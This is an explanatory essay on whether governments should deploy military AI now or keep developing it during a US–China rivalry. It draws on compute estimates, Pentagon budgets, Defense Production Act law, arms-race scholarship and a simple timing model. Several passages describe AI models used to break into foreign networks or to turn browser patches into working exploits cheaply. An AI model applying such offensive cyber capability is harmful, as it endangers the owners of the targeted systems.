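# Incentives to rapidly deploy military AI systems during a technological arms race

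## What does a government choose between when it deploys military AI or develops it further?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies, for work that ranges from paperwork and logistics to picking targets, steering drones and breaking into computer networks. The United States and China are the main competitors. Both must divide scarce resources, above all advanced chips, money and skilled people, between using the systems they have and building better ones. This choice is harder when a rival is close behind. A government that delays deployment may lose its advantage within months without having used it, but chips running its current model cannot train the next one at the same time.

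Suppose a government learns that a new model (a trained AI system) finds software flaws far better than anything its rival has. Its agencies could use the model to look for ways into the rival's military networks and to find flaws in their own before somebody else does. Suppose also that the government has 100,000 advanced chips to divide between this search and developing the model's successor. If it puts 80,000 on the search, it gets much more use out of the model now but delays the successor. The successor would arrive sooner with only 20,000 chips on the search, but the rival may repair its software or build an equal model before the agencies get through half their targets.

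American officials faced a similar choice in 2026. The AI company Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that was so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. In August a New York Times report, *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), described tests of how well Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, also wanted to use the model to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems. At the time, the Pentagon was feuding with Anthropic over limits on military use, and the Air Force had told contractors to purge the company's products. One recently departed senior official said that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". People in the administration believed that the United States was about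 six months ahead of China.

A government can learn of such an ability early if it tests models itself. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role in a new voluntary testing programme.

### What each option uses up

*Development* means the research, experiments and training that produce more capable AI. Training is the long computation that shapes a model from data, and a developer does it once per model. *Deployment* means putting an existing system to operational use. Both need *compute*, the processing capacity of AI chips, but deployment uses most of its compute for *inference*, which is running a trained model to get output. Inference grows with use, so if the agencies in the example want to search twice as much code, they need roughly twice the chips or twice the time.

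A *lead* is the time a rival needs to match a capability that one side has now. The *fielding lag* is the time between having a capable model and having armed forces that use it effectively. The *window of advantage* is the period in which one side has a usable military capability that its rival can neither match nor counter. If the lead is six months and the fielding lag is four, the window lasts at most two months, but if the fielding lag is seven months, there is no window. The window can also end early if the rival finds a counter. For example, a rival can counter a search for software flaws just by fixing the flaws, which it may be able to do without an equally capable model.

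The length of the fielding lag depends a lot on what counts as fielded. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. The point that matters in a war is when users have learned to do something better with the tool, and neither integration nor approval marks it.

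Deployment requires many resources besides chips. To search secret networks, the agencies need buildings and computers cleared for classified data, which are much scarcer than ordinary data centres. They also need data about the systems they want to search. Engineers have to connect the model to the tools analysts already use, and testers have to measure how often it reports flaws that don't exist or crashes a system it was only supposed to inspect. Analysts then need training to judge which of the many reported flaws are worth acting on. Some of these resources would be of little use to a research laboratory. For example, an intelligence analyst with a security clearance cannot take over the training of a large model, so assigning that analyst to the search takes nothing away from developing its successor. The trade-off is sharpest for chips and for the few engineers who could work on either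 deployment or development.

Money is a less clear case of a choice between deployment and development, because legislatures divide it into accounts. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) points out that most AI software American commanders use is bought with operations and maintenance funds, which also pay for exercises and repairs. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 drained those funds, and the navy was soon cutting training exercises and flight hours. President Trump ordered faster AI adoption in June, but the $87.6 billion emergency budget request that followed had no line dedicated to the software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey acknowledges that his company, Onebrief, sells planning software to the military and would gain from such a line, but the accounting point does not depend on that interest. Congress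 funds military research through a separate appropriation, so within a budget year, spending on a new AI tool may take money from flight hours long before it takes any from work on a better model.

### Who controls the chips

Unlike the government in the example, which could direct 100,000 chips as it liked, real governments own little of the computing power on which the most capable models run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. National laboratories are among the smaller owners. Governments outside the United States support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but according to Epoch AI even these seem to belong mostly to companies. The group's figure for China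 covers chips sold to companies based there, not chips held by the Chinese state.

The companies that build the leading models mostly rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably more than a million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. By that estimate, 100,000 H100s would be well under one per cent of the worldwide total.

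In practice, the government shares the decision in the example with the company that trained the model. The company decides how much of its rented compute goes to the successor. The government decides how much use to buy and on what terms, and it can try to influence the company's decision.

Governments ordinarily obtain AI models from companies through contracts. When American agencies wanted Mythos in April 2026, they could not simply requisition it and had to discuss terms with Anthropic, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) recounts. Contracts also set what a military may do with a model. The Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the two sides fell out when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to "any lawful use".

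Later that month the administration objected to Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to some 70 more companies, which would have brought the number of organisations with access to around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). One reason was security, and another was reportedly a fear that Anthropic had too little compute to serve the new users without hindering the government's own use. An official confirmed the objection, but The Edge Singapore noted that the concern about compute rests on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. If that report is right, the government's first competition for compute came from other users of Mythos, who wanted it largely to repair their own software, and not from the development of its successor.

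A government can also use the law to have its orders filled first. In the United States, it can do this under the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) separates two kinds of power in the act. The first is the priority order, which requires a supplier to serve the government before its other customers. Agencies regularly use such orders, for software as well as hardware. Under the Department of Energy's *DOE O 544.1B* (2026), a supplier has to meet the terms of a rated order even if this harms earlier customers without a rating. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts. Presidents used allocation to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but have hardly used it since, so nobody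 knows how much of it courts would allow.

The difference matters for the choice between use and research. A priority order could plausibly get the NSA more inference at the expense of Anthropic's commercial customers. It is much less clear that it could reach the compute a company reserves for training its next model, because that compute is not promised to another customer. Allocation might reach it under the broadest reading of the statute. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, and Rozenshtein suspects that the uncertainty was partly intentional, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without a court ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, most of the act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, and a bill before Congress would extend them by five years. Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense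 Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reported that Trump was still invoking the act in late October, to raise oil production.

Finally, a government can build its own data centres. It then decides directly what runs on them, but it has to fund them and wait for construction. Even the Pentagon, which plans new secure centres, expects to rely on private investment for much of its compute.

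### Is it an arms race?

Scholars usually define an arms race more narrowly than the politicians and journalists who routinely apply the term to this rivalry. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more states. The states must be roughly equal in capability and must be spending in response to each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25, as in the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914.

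The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to AI and concluded that there was no arms race. The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and capability, but not the one about spending. One estimate put American military research and development in AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe.

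The spending figure is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Wallace's test concerns how fast military budgets grow, whereas 0.7 per cent is a share of one budget in one year. It shows that AI was far too small an item to be driving an arms race in 2020, but not how fast that spending was growing. Spending may also be a poor measure for a technology that companies develop largely at their own expense, because an army can buy the use of a model for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. Scharre's answer to this last point was that most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, so counting it makes the race bigger but less of an *arms* race.

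In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Scharre put the AI share at about 1 per cent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". He reasoned that if American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the American military is five or ten years behind the laboratories in using their technology, then the laboratories' advantage "means nothing" on the battlefield, and the side that learns to use the technology first will gain. The five to ten years are a rough guess, but others also place the difficulty inside the armed forces. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasts the administration's call to "aggressively adopt AI" with doubts that the military can transform itself soon.

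American officials, by contrast, use the word freely. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, refers to a "race" throughout and at one point to "the AI arms race". The critic Jackie Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, reasonably objects that Hegseth assumed the race without arguing for it, and that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. Still, Hegseth and Scharre are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Hegseth wants to extend a lead in "integrating this technology", which is more or less what Scharre means by adoption, and Scharre also wants the Pentagon to move faster. They disagree about whether the contest deserves the name, and about how the name affects the people who use it.

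A government acts on what it expects its rival to do, whether or not the expectation is correct. An official who believes the rival will field a similar system in six months will see two more months of testing as losing a third of the lead, but one who expects no such system for ten years will see the same delay as minor. Hegseth reasoned explicitly from such an expectation, stating that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins".

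Scharre uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, to show how a tight schedule affects testing. Under time pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case doesn't prove that races cause accidents. It does show that a military organisation will skip tests to meet a deadline, and officials who believe they are in a race also face time pressure.

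The rival's officials reason the same way. Fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany towards chemical weapons in the First World War, and both sides suffered from gas while neither gained much militarily. Scharre therefore advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, arguing that such talk gives other states a reason to cut corners.

The belief affects research as well. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for the country to slow AI development, people inside and outside the administration replied, "What about China?" They treated the rivalry as a reason to keep building. The former official who likened shutting off Mythos to "unilateral disarmament" also cited rivalry, but to argue for continuing to use a model that already existed.

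## Do military use and AI research compete for the same chips?

The 100,000-chip example assumed that each chip could work either on the search for software flaws or on the successor model. That assumption is broadly true inside the companies that build the leading models. It is less true of armed forces, because their secret work has to run in separate buildings and their drones carry their own small processors. The Pentagon's only published figure for its wartime use of AI also implies very few chips by the standards of AI research.

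### How developers divide their compute

Before a company trains a new model, its researchers run many experiments to find out which ideas work. These experiments take much more compute than the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. OpenAI has to spend especially heavily on experiments because it works at the frontier, where many plausible directions are untested.

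OpenAI used more compute for experiments in 2024 than for final training and inference combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half for research and training and half for inference, with most of the inference serving around a billion users.

Anthropic still spends more on compute for research than for serving customers. Serving customers took less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, according to the company's prospectus (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). So two companies with similar products can divide their compute quite differently, and a government that wants more inference has more room to ask one of them for it than the other.

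These shares don't correspond exactly to development and deployment, because researchers also use inference. They have models write code, and they have a model attempt thousands of tasks so that its successor can learn from the results. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's own researchers use agents (models that carry out a series of steps on their own) to write code. That use, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. An intelligence analyst could instead use the same chips and the same model to answer questions. As researchers rely more on finished models, they increasingly compete with military users for chips to run the same model.

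Outsiders cannot see in detail how any company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish this breakdown regularly and let auditors check it. In their hypothetical example, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent sits idle. Most of the remainder goes to other research and to monitoring for misuse.

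### How far chips can move between uses

Dean and Larsen want the disclosures so that companies can verifiably slow AI progress by moving chips from research to serving customers. In their example, capabilities research falls from about two-thirds of compute to a fifth, and customers get half. The plan makes sense only if companies can move chips on that scale, and there is some evidence that they can. Anthropic has built software that assigns work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, though Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, notes that this took years of investment.

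Some chips are harder to move from running models to research. A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, whereas inference can run on small groups of chips in many places. Scattered or older chips are therefore more valuable for inference than for training. Contracts can also make chips harder to move. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models inside their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may not have enough control over the chips used this way to turn them over to research. These chips made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

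Classified work makes it harder to switch chips between military use and AI research. American intelligence agencies run their secret AI models mainly on Amazon's classified cloud, in data centres that are physically separate from commercial ones and follow stricter security rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, explains that companies cannot quickly convert commercial data centres for this work. Once Amazon has installed a chip in a classified building, Anthropic or OpenAI probably cannot use it for ordinary research either.

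Drones barely compete with AI research for chips. A drone that has to recognise a target after jamming has cut its radio link needs a small, cheap, low-power processor on board. Such a processor can run a compact vision model but is no use for training a large one. An army could buy many thousands of these drones without taking any data-centre chips from research, except those used to train the vision model.

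### A calculation from the Iran war

The Pentagon has published one figure that can be used to estimate the compute behind its wartime use of language models. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said its systems handled 894 million tokens (words or parts of words) a day in "agentic workflows" during the 2026 war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*.

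To process a token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each of its active parameters. These are the learned numbers that the model uses for that token. Companies rarely publish how many their best models have, so suppose the figure is 100 billion. Then:

- 894 million tokens × 2 × 100 billion parameters ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations a day.
- Divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
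- If each chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the work needs about 21 chips.

The speed in the last step is deliberately low. An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 10¹⁴ is about 5 per cent of its peak. At that peak, a single H100 could nearly have handled the whole workload, but chips that generate text run far below their peak because they spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

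OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, was some 80,000 times as large.

The true number may be much higher. Stanley did not say which models the Pentagon used or whether the 894 million included the text the agents read as well as the text they wrote. Agents often read far more than they write, for example when they summarize hundreds of intelligence reports in a page. Each token also takes more computation when the input is long, since the model has to relate it to everything that came before. And an army needs enough chips for its busiest hour, not the average one. The table applies three of these corrections one after another, all using fairly pessimistic guesses.

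| Assumption | Multiplies the need by | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | – | 21 |
| The model has a trillion active parameters | 10 | 210 |
| The agents also read 19 uncounted tokens for each counted one | 20 | 4,100 |
| The busiest hour needs five times the average | 5 | 21,000 |

Even 21,000 chips would be just over one per cent of OpenAI's fleet, and the Pentagon has since signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The calculation covers only agentic workflows, so it leaves out other uses of AI, such as software that picks out vehicles in satellite images. But it would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the war's use of language models to have held back frontier research.

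### How much military use would have to grow

About half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. At that share, its research compute came to about 870,000 H100s at the end of the year. Under the original assumptions, military use would have to grow about 420-fold to equal one per cent of that, and about 4,200-fold to equal ten per cent, at which point the Pentagon would be processing 3.8 trillion tokens a day.

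Some uses of AI are growing that fast. If military use doubled every month, as coding by agents recently did among OpenAI's researchers, it would grow 4,200-fold in a year. OpenAI's fleet has also been growing, by about fourfold a year, so military use would take a little over fourteen months to reach ten per cent of the half used for research. Better software and chips would delay the date further. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than the number of raw operations chips could perform, which grew 2.6 times. There is no evidence that military use is doubling monthly, and an army whose users still need training would struggle to sustain that rate for a year.

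Summaries of intelligence reports are unlikely to produce such growth, because the numbers of reports and of officers to read the summaries are limited. Hacking is more likely to produce it. On the same assumptions, the 80,000 chips that the government in the example used to search for software flaws could process about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, nearly 3,900 times the Iran figure. The search could use all of that capacity if there were enough software worth searching.

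Prices give another way to estimate how much compute a military hacking campaign would use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which an openly available model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. At that price, an agency could attack a million targets for $1 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A million-target campaign over three months would cost about a tenth of that, and researchers would notice if it ran on their company's chips. There may not be a million targets as valuable as a browser, but an agency might also pay much more than $1,000 to attack a well-defended one.

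### Why officials call compute a bottleneck

In the speech where he gave the token figure, Stanley also said that "compute is a bottleneck". He added that his biggest fear was now whether the department could keep up with its own users' demand, rather than the adversary. Such worries go back at least to autumn 2024, when GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Budget Forces Tough Compute Decisions as AI Evolves* quoted defence officials who found compute scarce and expensive.

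Stanley was talking about future demand, which partly explains why a department that may have needed a few dozen chips, or at worst some tens of thousands, would run short in a country whose companies have millions. The larger reason is probably that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are short of *cleared capacity*, meaning chips in data centres approved for secret work, and commercial chips cannot simply substitute for these.

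According to the New York Times report, the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could house it, so the CIA, the NSA and others on classified networks had trouble testing or using the newest models. Meanwhile, anyone could use ChatGPT on commercial chips. The agencies could have taken some problems to unclassified networks, but that would have risked exposing secrets.

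The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, partly worked around the shortage by letting the NSA keep using Mythos, which can also run on the previous generation of chips. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. At least for the NSA, the hardware it already had became a reason to prefer one company's model over another's.

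As a longer-term remedy, the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, partly for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell. When the New York Times reported the request, Congress had not yet agreed to it, and the administration was redirecting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for Amazon and others to build the data centres. That wait adds to the fielding lag, and a government cannot shorten it by telling a laboratory to stop its experiments.

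The Army wants data centres built on its land. Its call for ideas from industry had drawn 200 proposals by June 2026, according to Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*. In November the Army opened thousands of acres at nine bases to private builders of AI data centres. These data centres must generate their own power and be able to supply the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers*. Land and power will help, but a data centre on a base still needs security approval before it can store classified information.

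There is also a general shortage of chips. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent that year. Anthropic has had outages and has at times rationed its service at peak hours. During this shortage, the government competes with research when it buys superchips, because laboratories cannot rent the ones installed in classified buildings.

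The competition is still small. The $9 billion request is a little less than Anthropic now spends on compute in three months. It is also under one per cent of what companies worldwide were on course to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026, which Epoch AI put at close to $1 trillion. If the spy agencies got everything they asked for, the laboratories would get slightly fewer chips and get them a little later.

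### What a priority order could reach

The government could also try to get chips through the Defense Production Act. A priority order under the act puts the government ahead of a supplier's other customers, but its effect on military AI would depend on which supplier received it.

An order to Anthropic or OpenAI would probably yield more inference without affecting their experiments. An order to Nvidia could bring superchips to a classified data centre sooner if the building was ready. It would not bind TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because the act does not apply to factories abroad.

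An order to a cloud company might affect research more, because the laboratories rent their chips from such companies. Anthropic is a customer of Amazon, for example, and a priority government order could plausibly go ahead of Anthropic's, whether Anthropic wanted the chips for users or for experiments. No court has tested this, and Amazon could reply that commercial chips are no use for secret work.

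There is no public record of the government using the act to obtain AI compute. Hegseth's threat of February 2026, described in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), concerned the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, not the number of chips available to run them. Agencies do not announce every priority order, so they may have issued some for AI compute quietly. But the known responses to the spy agencies' shortage were a budget request, a transfer of funds and permission to keep using a model that ran on older chips.

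### When deployment helps research

A company that sells its models often supports its research by using chips to serve customers, because those customers pay for the next round of experiments. The analysis so far has left out this revenue and counted every chip used to run models as a loss to research. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. If a third of that compute served customers, slightly more than the share for the half-year, each dollar spent on serving them brought in about six dollars of revenue. A company that moved all its chips from customers to research would have more for research this month but would soon be unable to pay for them.

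Military customers probably contribute little to this effect. The Pentagon's AI contracts had a potential value of just over $550 million in August 2023, according to a Brookings Institution count cited by GovCIO Media & Research. Spending has surely risen since, but it would have to rise a great deal to matter to a company that earns $11.6 billion in three months.

Use also produces data that a company can train its next model on, such as customers' questions and their corrections to the answers. Dean and Larsen's example sets aside 2 per cent of compute for customer use that produces this kind of data. Military use could supply data that no company can get elsewhere, such as footage from drones that missed their targets. That data would help most in training narrow systems for the same job. A general model that already learns from millions of programmers and office workers would improve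 less from use by a few thousand intelligence analysts.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so an analyst's corrections stay on those networks unless an agency decides to release them, which it has good reasons not to do. The military can still use such data itself, and Vincent reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon was starting to deploy leading models tuned for military work. Tuning improves the model the armed forces already have, but it doesn't necessarily help improve the model's successor.

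How much deployment helps research also depends on how long a government is prepared to wait. Revenue can pay for more chips, but making them and building data centres to house them takes time. Anthropic has committed $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that only starts between 2028 and 2031. If a lead lasts six months, a company mostly has to divide the chips it already has between deployment and research, and revenue from today's users will pay for research after the lead has gone.

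## When does a temporary lead make it worth deploying now?

A government that expects to lose its lead in six months has to weigh what it could do with its present AI in that time against what a few more months of research would add. Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades, though they mostly ask when a state that expects to weaken will go to war. Their work explains why such a state might act early. How early it would act can partly be calculated, and a shorter lead favours immediate use only up to a point.

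### Windows in the study of war

Writers on strategy have called shifts in military power "windows" since the 1970s. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), uses the word for a period when a state's relative strength is declining or about to decline. A state that is losing a chance to attack has a window of opportunity, and one that is losing the ability to defend itself has a window of vulnerability. Both give the declining state a reason to prefer war now to war later, while the rising state would rather delay war until it has finished rising. With a first-move advantage, by contrast, each side gains by attacking before the other, even if neither expects to weaken.

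Japan in 1941 is one of Van Evera's main cases. Its naval planners put their fleet at 70 per cent of the American one in late 1941. They expected this to fall to 50 per cent in 1943, the minimum they thought would give them a chance of victory, and to 30 per cent in 1944. An American embargo had also left Japan with at most two years' supply of oil. In October the army's chief of staff refused to spend another four or five days on study, and Japan's leaders seem never to have seriously discussed whether they could win. Van Evera doubts that Japan would otherwise have attacked a country with ten times its industrial power. He also thinks that waiting until the spring of 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan would by then have seen that a German victory, on which its plan depended, was less likely.

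War is destructive, so a declining state and its rising rival would both do better with a deal that gave the declining state what it could expect to win by fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why they may fail to make one. The rising state may have to spread its concessions over several years, and by the later years it will be strong enough to stop making them. The declining state foresees this and fights while it is still stronger.

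Powell gives an exact condition, building on a model by the political scientist James Fearon. Two patient states are dividing a territory. War would destroy a fraction d of its value, and the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ. The declining state is sure to fight if

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

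A war between nuclear-armed rivals could easily destroy more than half of what they were fighting over, so the condition gives them little reason to start one over a lead in AI. But a state can use such a lead without a war, for instance by copying files from its rival's networks or repairing its own. By the same arithmetic, if that destroyed one per cent of what was at stake, a shift of just over one percentage point would be enough. The formula doesn't apply exactly, since espionage rarely settles who owns a territory. Still, it suggests that governments with an expiring lead should be tempted to deploy AI far more often than to start a war.

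Some scholars doubt that states respond much to windows of opportunity. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether they do in *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), which Van Evera counts among the sceptical articles. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein later criticised deterrence theory for assuming that adversaries look for opportunities and "pounce when they find them". Their own case studies pointed to need as the motive for using force. Lebow's *The Past and Future of War* examined wars since 1648 and found that rising and great powers fought much more often for standing than for security or material gain. His *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) reports that many leaders who used force after 1945 showed no sign of having tried to assess the balance of power. It finds miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of the cases.

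Van Evera's evidence does not really resolve these doubts. He chose his cases partly because their leaders saw large or changing windows, and he did not test whether states with larger windows fight more wars, because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. His cases show how leaders reason once they believe their advantage is expiring, but they are a poor guide to how often that belief leads to war. Van Evera also thinks many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the side that started them. An official who argues for acting now because a window is closing may therefore be sincere but wrong about whether it will help.

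### Three motives for early deployment

A government that deploys early may want gains it can keep after its lead ends, a stronger bargaining position, or protection in case of war. These goals require different systems and different levels of secrecy.

Using an advantage before it expires makes most sense when the gains outlast the advantage. Powell describes states that use temporary power to "lock in" a share of future benefits. Files copied from a rival remain useful after the rival has repaired its software, and so do the repairs an agency has made to its own software. A drone that can outfly the enemy's current drones brings no lasting gain unless there is a war. In peacetime, this motive therefore applies mainly to intelligence and hacking, and the government can keep the whole effort secret.

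Deterrence and bargaining, by contrast, require the rival to know about the capability or at least suspect it. Hacking is awkward for this purpose because a state that proves it can enter a network also prompts the owner to look for the vulnerability.

The United States had a more visible temporary advantage in the early 1950s. Its annual defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and Van Evera shows that its diplomacy hardened as its forces grew. In 1950 and 1951, officials planned only a mild response to an attack on Berlin, but from 1952 they planned to respond with general war. In 1953 President Eisenhower briefly wondered whether the country had a duty to start a war "at the most propitious moment", but the United States never did. In Van Evera's view, one reason was that the country was going to lose its superiority but not fall behind, so waiting was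 not very frightening.

Advisers also urged Eisenhower to seek a settlement with the Soviet Union while the United States was ahead. Powell's problem applies to any such settlement, since the rival may abandon it after catching up. A payment already made or a prisoner already released is therefore worth more than a promise of good behaviour. Deterrence also has a running cost, because it works only while the forces behind it stay in service. Eisenhower feared that bearing this cost indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or towards dictatorship. A state that deters with AI has to keep chips, staff and data centres continuously available, whereas an agency using AI to copy a set of files can return its chips to research once it has finished.

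A state that thinks it may be fighting next year has reason to deploy AI now as insurance, even if its rival's systems are equally good, because it wants tested systems and trained users. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that armed forces prepare for the worst case, and that uncertainty about what AI can do makes them value quick integration even more. But the prospect of war can also be a reason to wait. In 1950 and 1951, American officials wanted to avoid provoking a war until their build-up had gone further. They could wait because they thought they had some control over when a war would come. The case for deploying early as insurance is stronger when a state has less control over that timing.

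### A model of when to switch

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, a state puts all its compute into research and later moves all of it to deployment.

- While the compute is in research, capability grows at a continuous rate g per year. With g = 1 it becomes about 2.7 times as great in a year, and with g = 4 about 55 times. It stops growing once the compute moves.
- Benefits begin after the fielding lag F and are proportional to capability.
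- Benefits end at time T, counted from today, when the window closes.

If the state does research for a time t and then switches, its total benefit is

e^(gt) × (T − F − t).

The first factor is the system's capability at the switch, and the second is the time left to use it. One more month of research raises the first and takes a month off the second. When there is plenty of time left, a month is a small fraction of it and research is worth the delay. As the closing date approaches, each month becomes a larger fraction of what remains. The gain and the loss balance when the remaining time of use is exactly 1/g, so the best switching date is

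T − F − 1/g,

or today if that is negative.

A state that has time for research therefore always plans for the same period of use, which is 12 months when g = 1 and three months when g = 4. If the state finds while planning that the window will close later than it expected, it should spend the extra time on research. The table shows four cases, with benefits measured in months of use of today's system.

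| T (months) | F (months) | g (per year) | Best switching date | Benefit at best date | Benefit if it switches at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 1 | Month 3 | 15.4 | 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | At once | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | Month 2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | any | None | 0 | 0 |

With 18 months available, three months of research is best, but it adds less than 3 per cent to the benefit, so the timing matters little. With only six months, the same rate of progress and the same lag, a government should deploy at once. But six months is long enough to justify some research if capability grows quickly and the armed forces can field a system in a month, as in the third case. In the fourth case, the rival catches up before the system enters service, so deployment achieves nothing.

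Short windows thus favour immediate deployment, unless they are shorter than the fielding lag. With a three-month lag and g = 1, a state should do some research first if its window is longer than 15 months, and deploy at once if it is between three and 15 months. If the window is shorter than three months, the state should leave its chips in research, because it will lose this advantage whatever it does.

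The lag matters most when time is short. Cutting it from three months to two raises the benefit by a third in the six-month case, from 3 to 4, but by only about 9 per cent in the 18-month case. Much of the work that shortens the lag uses hardly any chips, so a government can start it while the laboratory is still doing research, before it has decided when to deploy.

### Adding the risk of war

A small change to the model covers insurance. Suppose that the deployed system is valuable only if a war breaks out while it is in service and the window is still open. The yearly risk of war is a constant h. With h = 0.5 there is a 39 per cent chance of war within a year. (It is less than 50 per cent because a war that has already begun cannot begin again.) There is no fielding lag. The expected benefit is then proportional to

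e^(gt) × (e^(−ht) − e^(−hT)).

The bracket is the probability that war breaks out after the switch but before the window closes. The best deployment phase, meaning the time from the switch to the closing date, becomes

−ln(1 − h/g) / h.

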